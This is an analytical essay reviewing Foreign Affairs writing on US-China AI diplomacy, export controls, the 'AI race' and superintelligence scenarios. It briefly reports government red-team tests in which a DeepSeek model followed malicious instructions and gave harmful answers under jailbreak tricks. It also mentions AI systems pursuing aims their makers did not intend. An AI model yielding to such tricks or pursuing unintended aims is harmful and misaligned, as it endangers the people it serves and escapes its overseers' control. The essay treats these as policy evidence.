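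The two policies have coexisted so far. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The meeting went ahead, and AI was on the agenda. But talking requires little of Beijing, and The Strategist's doubt was about something more demanding. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) warns against the obvious trade of Chinese safety measures for American chips, because a government that takes up safety as a concession to a rival will do it half-heartedly.

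Verification is the hardest problem. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser during the first official talks, grants the nuclear analogy "some merit". But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) points out that counting algorithms and working out what each can do is very different from counting missiles. The IAEA has long experience in telling a nuclear power program from a weapons program, but the same AI model can speed up medical research and help someone kill. Some of the danger also comes from terrorists, or from AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and arms control agreements between states were not designed for either.

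Kissinger and Allison saw the problem but offered no method for solving it. One partial answer is to start with promises that need no checking because each side gains from keeping them whatever the other does. For example, a government that keeps AI out of its nuclear launch decisions mainly protects itself. Sheehan bases his approach, "AI safety in parallel", on this idea. Each country acts for its own reasons and the two share what they learn, with a binding agreement welcome but not required. He admits that this may not be enough.

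### Sharing tests

In April 2026 the magazine published a narrower case for cooperation, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. Knight and Singer (2026) wanted the two countries to share methods for finding and reducing risks, without slowing innovation. To show Americans that this was in their own interest, they cited U.S. government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. The DeepSeek model also gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time when testers used standard tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems.

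Under Knight and Singer's plan, the countries would discuss how to look for dangers but not share what they find. They could compare ways of organizing red teams, which attack a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless substitutes. They could discuss filters and other safeguards outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

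Knight and Singer's nuclear precedent is the sharing of technology to prevent unauthorized use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examined that history and found that earlier engagement had helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, while the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a good argument for starting talks early. RAND also cautioned that safety technology is often dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful ends too.

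The line between how to test and what the tests find is therefore less clear than Knight and Singer suggest. Sheehan, who also favors exchanges on testing, notes that in some areas working out how to test for an ability comes close to working out how to build it. He would accept sharing that adds a little capability if it makes models much safer, such as a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. That rule is reasonable, but someone has to estimate those percentages before sharing anything.

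Knight and Singer also cite gene editing. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed the practice and set up a national ethics committee. The case shows that Beijing will adopt foreign safety norms without a treaty, but it is an easy case because the ban did not require China to give up any military or commercial advantage over the United States.

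### Armies in a hurry

Most of the magazine's essays on military AI have favored adopting it quickly. The main exception was an early one, "Killer Apps" (May/June 2019), in which Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, argued that the real danger was that belief in a race would push every country to field unsafe systems, not that a country would fall behind. In "A Force for the Future" (May/June 2022), Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, beginning with high-benefit, low-risk uses. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, made a similar case in "AI Is Already at War" (November/December 2023), but she also wanted better testing. The most impatient were Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had by then founded a drone company. In "America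 Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future" (September/October 2024), they called for large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons and quicker procurement. These positions are compatible if testing grows as fast as purchasing, but Scharre argued that in a race it usually won't.

Kissinger's last essay, "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", came out in November 2024, a year after his death. He wrote it with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and it draws on their book *Genesis*. The three expected AI to speed up war and make strategy more objective, and they insisted that people remain responsible for the use of force. They were more pessimistic about relations between rival countries than Kissinger had been with Allison, because they expected each country to fear that another was about to reach superintelligence first. They also said much less about how to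 negotiate.

### The talks since 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan concedes the session produced no significant results but says both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Knight and Singer call it a failure. The United States had sent technical experts, while China had sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls.

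In November 2024 the two presidents jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Hardly anyone would disagree, but according to Sullivan the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing would be seen to differ from Moscow if it agreed.

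Official talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at the Beijing summit in May 2026.

China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the new dialogue had held its first session during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that specific issues would wait until November. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments confirmed the November date and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

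A channel is of little use until both sides know when to use it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed open questions, such as what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session for November, but no public report of it seems to have appeared by early December.

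The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer, as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement.

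### Did the essay matter?

Kissinger and Allison got a good part of what they asked for. Biden and Xi talked about AI within five weeks, official talks followed, and experts from both countries have held Track II meetings. On October 30, 2023, seventeen days after the essay, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in 2025. Congress did not create the commission, although a bipartisan bill for one had been before the House since June 2023, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

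The timing makes it hard to give the essay much credit. An executive order of that size takes months to write, and seven leading companies had already promised the White House in July that they would test their models. Officials were preparing the Woodside meeting before the essay appeared. If the nuclear statement took more than a year, work on it must have begun by about the time of that meeting. Kissinger had also met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, so even if his views reached the two leaders, it may not have been through the magazine.

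The four tests show only weak evidence of the essay's influence. No official has said publicly that the essay changed their mind. Sullivan mentions "many commentators" who draw the nuclear parallel, but does not name Kissinger or Allison. Both governments rarely use the term "arms control" for AI, and speak instead of dialogue, risks and incidents.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue are closer to the 2026 essay. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models. This similarity does not prove influence, because Sheehan and others were recommending the same thing. The clearest sign that anyone used Knight and Singer's essay is a citation on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. For Kissinger and Allison, the decision at Woodside to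 begin official talks is the one most worth investigating. A memo or a participant's recollection could show that their essay helped put AI on that agenda, but none has surfaced.

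## Essays on superintelligence and the race between the United States and China

How much the United States can spend on safety or concede in talks with China depends on how far ahead it is and how much that lead matters. In Foreign Affairs, debate over both questions began in early 2023 with "Innovation Power", by Eric Schmidt, who had investments in the industry he was writing about. Schmidt defined innovation power as the ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, he expected it to decide the competition with China within a decade. He argued that leads compound because faster computers help people build still faster ones.

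Technology executives concluded from this kind of thinking that regulation could give China the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate in May 2023 that slowing American industry might let "China or somebody else" move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, replied that China was in no position to take advantage. Chinese researchers told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The models also depended on American research and chips. The three authors found 17 models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones.

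Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than American ones. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not count to 10, because eight and nine together allude to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that Washington could regulate from "a position of strength".

### How big is the lead?

Their estimate of China's lag proved too high. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. Toner and her coauthors were right that the United States led, since every model at the frontier in that period was American. Their comparison of Chinese laboratories to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream still fits, though the gap is now much smaller.

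Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 vary with the method. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, about four months behind the best closed models. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the national gap at two or three months. Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures test performance, found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily (2026) was reporting a gap of about 3 percent.

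A small average gap between American and Chinese models can hide a large gap in an important ability such as hacking. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for general ability in July, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But when British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability, it scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

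The shrinking American lead weakens part of the case for regulation. A testing rule that delayed every American model by three months would use up an eighth of a two-year lead, but almost half of a seven-month one. But the lead shrank even though Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models by mid-2026, and Chinese companies caught up under stricter rules than their American rivals had. Regulation does not seem to have decided the pace.

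### A bargain with the companies

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, accept that there is a race and worry that the United States could lose it. American AI has relied on private money until now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. Buchanan and Collins argue that the companies now need things they can't buy without the government's help.

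Electricity comes first in the proposal, and Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about what Argentina uses. (The essay discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic.) The government would speed up permits and grid connections so that companies would not move their most important data centers to the Gulf. It would also welcome foreign scientists, since 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad, and help companies keep Chinese spies from stealing their models.

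In return, the companies would help the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI and would cooperate more closely on safety tests. Buchanan and Collins recall that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany was the first to master it.

The essay overstates one point in its comparison with China. In some months China has installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean power, almost double what American AI companies are supposed to need over several years. But much of that is solar, which on average produces well under a fifth of its rated capacity, and data centers run day and night. China's total electricity output, more than twice that of the United States, is better evidence.

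A more basic problem is that neither party could easily withhold its half of the bargain. New power lines and visas would benefit the whole industry, including a company that refused to work with the Pentagon, and the safety tests would stay voluntary. Buchanan and Collins take the American railroads as their model and praise the government's rules on air brakes and couplings. But those rules were compulsory, and Congress passed them in 1893, some sixty years after the first railroads opened and after many brakemen had been killed or maimed. Buchanan and Collins accept that Washington may have to consider sweeping regulation if a single user could cause a catastrophe, but they leave it out of the bargain.

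### A race without a finish line

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, thinks the usual picture of the race is wrong. In July 2025, he and Jim Mitre identified five races, which are listed in geopoliticsagi's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*: the race to innovate, the race to bring AI into national security, the race to bring it into the economy, the race to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses, and a "race to the bottom". They thought the United States had a narrow lead in innovation but was in a far more precarious position in the other four.

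Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*, argues that the race has no single finish line. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, so the Americans can train larger models and serve more customers. (These shares are rough; Winter-Levy and Leicht put the two countries' combined share at 90 percent.) China could still lead in spreading cheap models abroad and in putting AI into robots and factories. Kahl considers this "asymmetric" division more plausible than victory for either country, and wants Washington to prepare for a long competition while working with Beijing on shared risks.

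The spread of Chinese models supports his argument. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2 percent of global AI use to 30 percent during 2025. That overstates their reach, because the data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose among many companies' models. Most people who use ChatGPT never use OpenRouter. But developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so their choices are a fair sign of where Chinese models can compete.

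Kahl's view is most vulnerable on superintelligence. If an AI system could do AI research better than people can, each model might build its successor faster, and a lead in models could turn into a lead in weapons, robots and other technologies. The race would then have something like a finish line after all. Kahl describes the competition as it looks now, while people who expect superintelligence are predicting how it will change.

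### Eight possible worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask three questions, each with two possible answers. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive at some tasks and poor at others? Can rivals copy breakthroughs easily? Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate what others invent and spread it cheaply? The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

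The government should pick the scenario it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, had similarly urged Washington to plan for crises that could arrive within the decade, even if officials doubted AI's prospects.

Chip export controls show how the method works. They began under Trump, and Biden greatly expanded them in October 2022. China is racing in all three of the worlds below.

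| World | Superintelligence? | Easy to copy? | What Sullivan and Feldman expect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce |
| Three | Yes | Yes | They buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| Seven | No | Yes | Little benefit, and possible harm to American exports |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a frontier model takes 100,000 advanced chips for three months, and that the controls leave a Chinese laboratory with only 20,000. The laboratory then needs 15 months, so the controls delay it by a year. In World One that year could be decisive, because the first country to reach superintelligence might gain a permanent lead.

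In World Three, the laboratory can use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. If this cuts the computing needed by 90 percent, the laboratory finishes in six weeks with 20,000 chips. It would have finished in nine days with 100,000, so the controls delay it by only about five weeks. If China can make equally good chips itself, the controls cause no delay.

In World Seven, the same five weeks delay only a useful product. The United States and China compete to have other countries adopt their systems, and Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls might even hurt the United States in that competition. They may be giving up on controls too quickly here. Companies need chips to answer customers' requests as well as to train models, so a shortage also limits how many foreign customers a Chinese company can serve. Open-weight models avoid this limit because customers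 run them on their own chips, which gives a country short of chips a good reason to give its models away.

A gap of a few months between the United States and China suggests that copying is fairly easy. The Asia Society's article points out that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening export controls. That doesn't prove the controls failed, since China might have drawn level without them, and Washington also loosened some of them in 2025. Sullivan and Feldman admit that the controls themselves partly determine how hard it is to catch up.

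The framework also includes no probabilities. Two officials who agree on everything in the table can still recommend opposite policies if one thinks World One is likely and the other thinks World Seven is, but the framework gives them a clearer idea of what they disagree about.

American policy has drawn on both. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. The theory was that selling "good enough" chips would earn American companies money and keep China on American standards without threatening the American lead. That reasoning fits World Seven, as does the 2025 action plan's goal of exporting the whole American "stack", from chips to applications. A scholar at Fudan University sees it as a shift from denying China technology to fighting for the global market. But the November 2026 restrictions make more sense if a few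 months' delay matters a lot.

Kahl does not believe in a single decisive race, yet he also worries that selling the chips would help Chinese companies spread cheaper AI around the world and put it into machines. His argument requires only that chips matter for competing in markets, with or without superintelligence, so it is useful for testing Sullivan and Feldman's pessimism about controls in World Seven.

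### Mallaby's trilemma

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book about DeepMind, cares less about who is ahead. In the spring of 2026 he wrote in Foreign Affairs about an "AI trilemma", in which Washington is trying to protect national security, keep the economy innovating and reassure an anxious public, though these goals conflict. He explained his position in a June interview, which the Council published as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*.

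The "delusion" is the belief that the first country to build AGI wins. Mallaby expects companies and armies to adopt even a brilliant model slowly, because they must first settle who is liable for its mistakes, get customers' consent and build data centers to run it. His argument is persuasive about the economy but less so about AI research, where a laboratory could use its own model without waiting for anyone else.

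Mallaby has a remedy for each part of the trilemma:

- A federal authority would test frontier models before release and could block dangerous ones, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.
- The United States and China would agree to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Mallaby would relax some chip controls to get this.
- Workers who had to take lower-paid jobs would receive wage insurance, young Americans would get accounts holding shares in AI companies, and taxes would shift from labor to capital.

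In economics, a trilemma is a choice in which a government can have any two of three things but not all three. Mallaby uses the term more loosely, since his remedies pursue all three goals at once.

Mallaby's main worry is open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off the hackers who used their models in a cyberattack in Mexico, but nobody can cut off attackers who have downloaded a model. Mallaby thinks Chinese laboratories will match Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in April 2026, and then publish the result. He estimated that China was eight months behind but said the gap could be as many as 15, so the laboratories would match Mythos between December 2026 and July 2027.

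Three weeks after the interview, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Kimi K3's poor hacking score suggests that the danger Mallaby described had not arrived by July. The danger is still a concern, because Chinese models have tended to close such gaps within about a year.

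Trading chips for safety is the weakest part of Mallaby's plan. It is open to Sheehan's objection that Beijing would be half-hearted about safety measures it had sold as a concession. Mallaby adds that a stronger China might be stabilizing, since the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. But the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War came in 1962, thirteen years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The better argument for a deal is that a terrorist with a Chinese model would threaten China too.

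Mallaby would offer other countries their own "kill switch" over the AI they use if they joined the agreement. Winter-Levy and Leicht doubt that such countries can count on anyone's goodwill, and advise them to secure access to frontier models and to control something the great powers need, as the Netherlands does with the machines that make advanced chips.

### Officials writing about their own policies

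Several of these authors had helped make the policies they were judging. Sullivan was national security adviser when Biden expanded the chip controls. Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI and, according to a Foreign Affairs podcast note, "crafted the Biden administration's AI strategy". Collins directed technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Feldman had built AI systems for the government.

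Experience like this teaches them what a government can do, but also gives them a record to defend. Buchanan and Collins praise Biden's work on energy, visas and chips, and criticize Trump on all three. Sullivan deserves some credit for describing worlds in which his own chip controls would be nearly useless.

The essays do poorly on the four tests of influence. Some of their ideas have been reused, but rarely in government. A Mexican university's observatory summarized Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. Six months after Kahl's essay, *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper produced with Austria's defense ministry, called the competition "the race that isn't one". But the Lowy Institute has also published the argument that the race has no clear end point, so Späth may have found it elsewhere than in Foreign Affairs. Ding testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee three months after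 his essay with Toner and Xiao, but his testimony (Ding, 2023) drew on an article he had written for an academic journal.

Industry also promoted the idea of a race through advertising. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, addressed to Trump the day after the 2025 inauguration. It read "America Must Win the AI War." Essays compete for influence with such lobbying and with officials' existing beliefs.

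No decision seems to have followed from the essays. The chip controls of 2022 came before all of them. In the November/December 2025 issue, Buchanan and Collins warned against loosening the controls, but Trump approved the H200 sales in December. In June 2026, Mallaby said he had recently heard a senior Trump administration official who showed no understanding of the proliferation problem.

### What experts expect by 2035

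The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published on July 30, 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 people from around the world who knew about AI, security, governance, civil society or law. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent its governance would be.

Most respondents were pessimistic about governance. More than 80 percent scored it below 50, and the median score was 29. Over 70 percent thought that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make it more coherent.

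The experts split on how many actors would be able to build frontier models. About 46 percent expected only two or three, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60. This question is close to Sullivan and Feldman's about copying, and the experts are as divided on it as the essayists are. Neither description covers a world with eight frontier developers. About 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI in fewer hands.

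The survey can't show what anyone learned from Foreign Affairs. CFR chose the respondents for their expertise, whether or not they read the magazine, and asked them for forecasts. It published no comparison of readers with nonreaders, or of the same people before and after reading an essay. An expert who expects weak governance in 2035 may have got that idea from reading Bremmer and Suleyman or from watching governments fail to agree.
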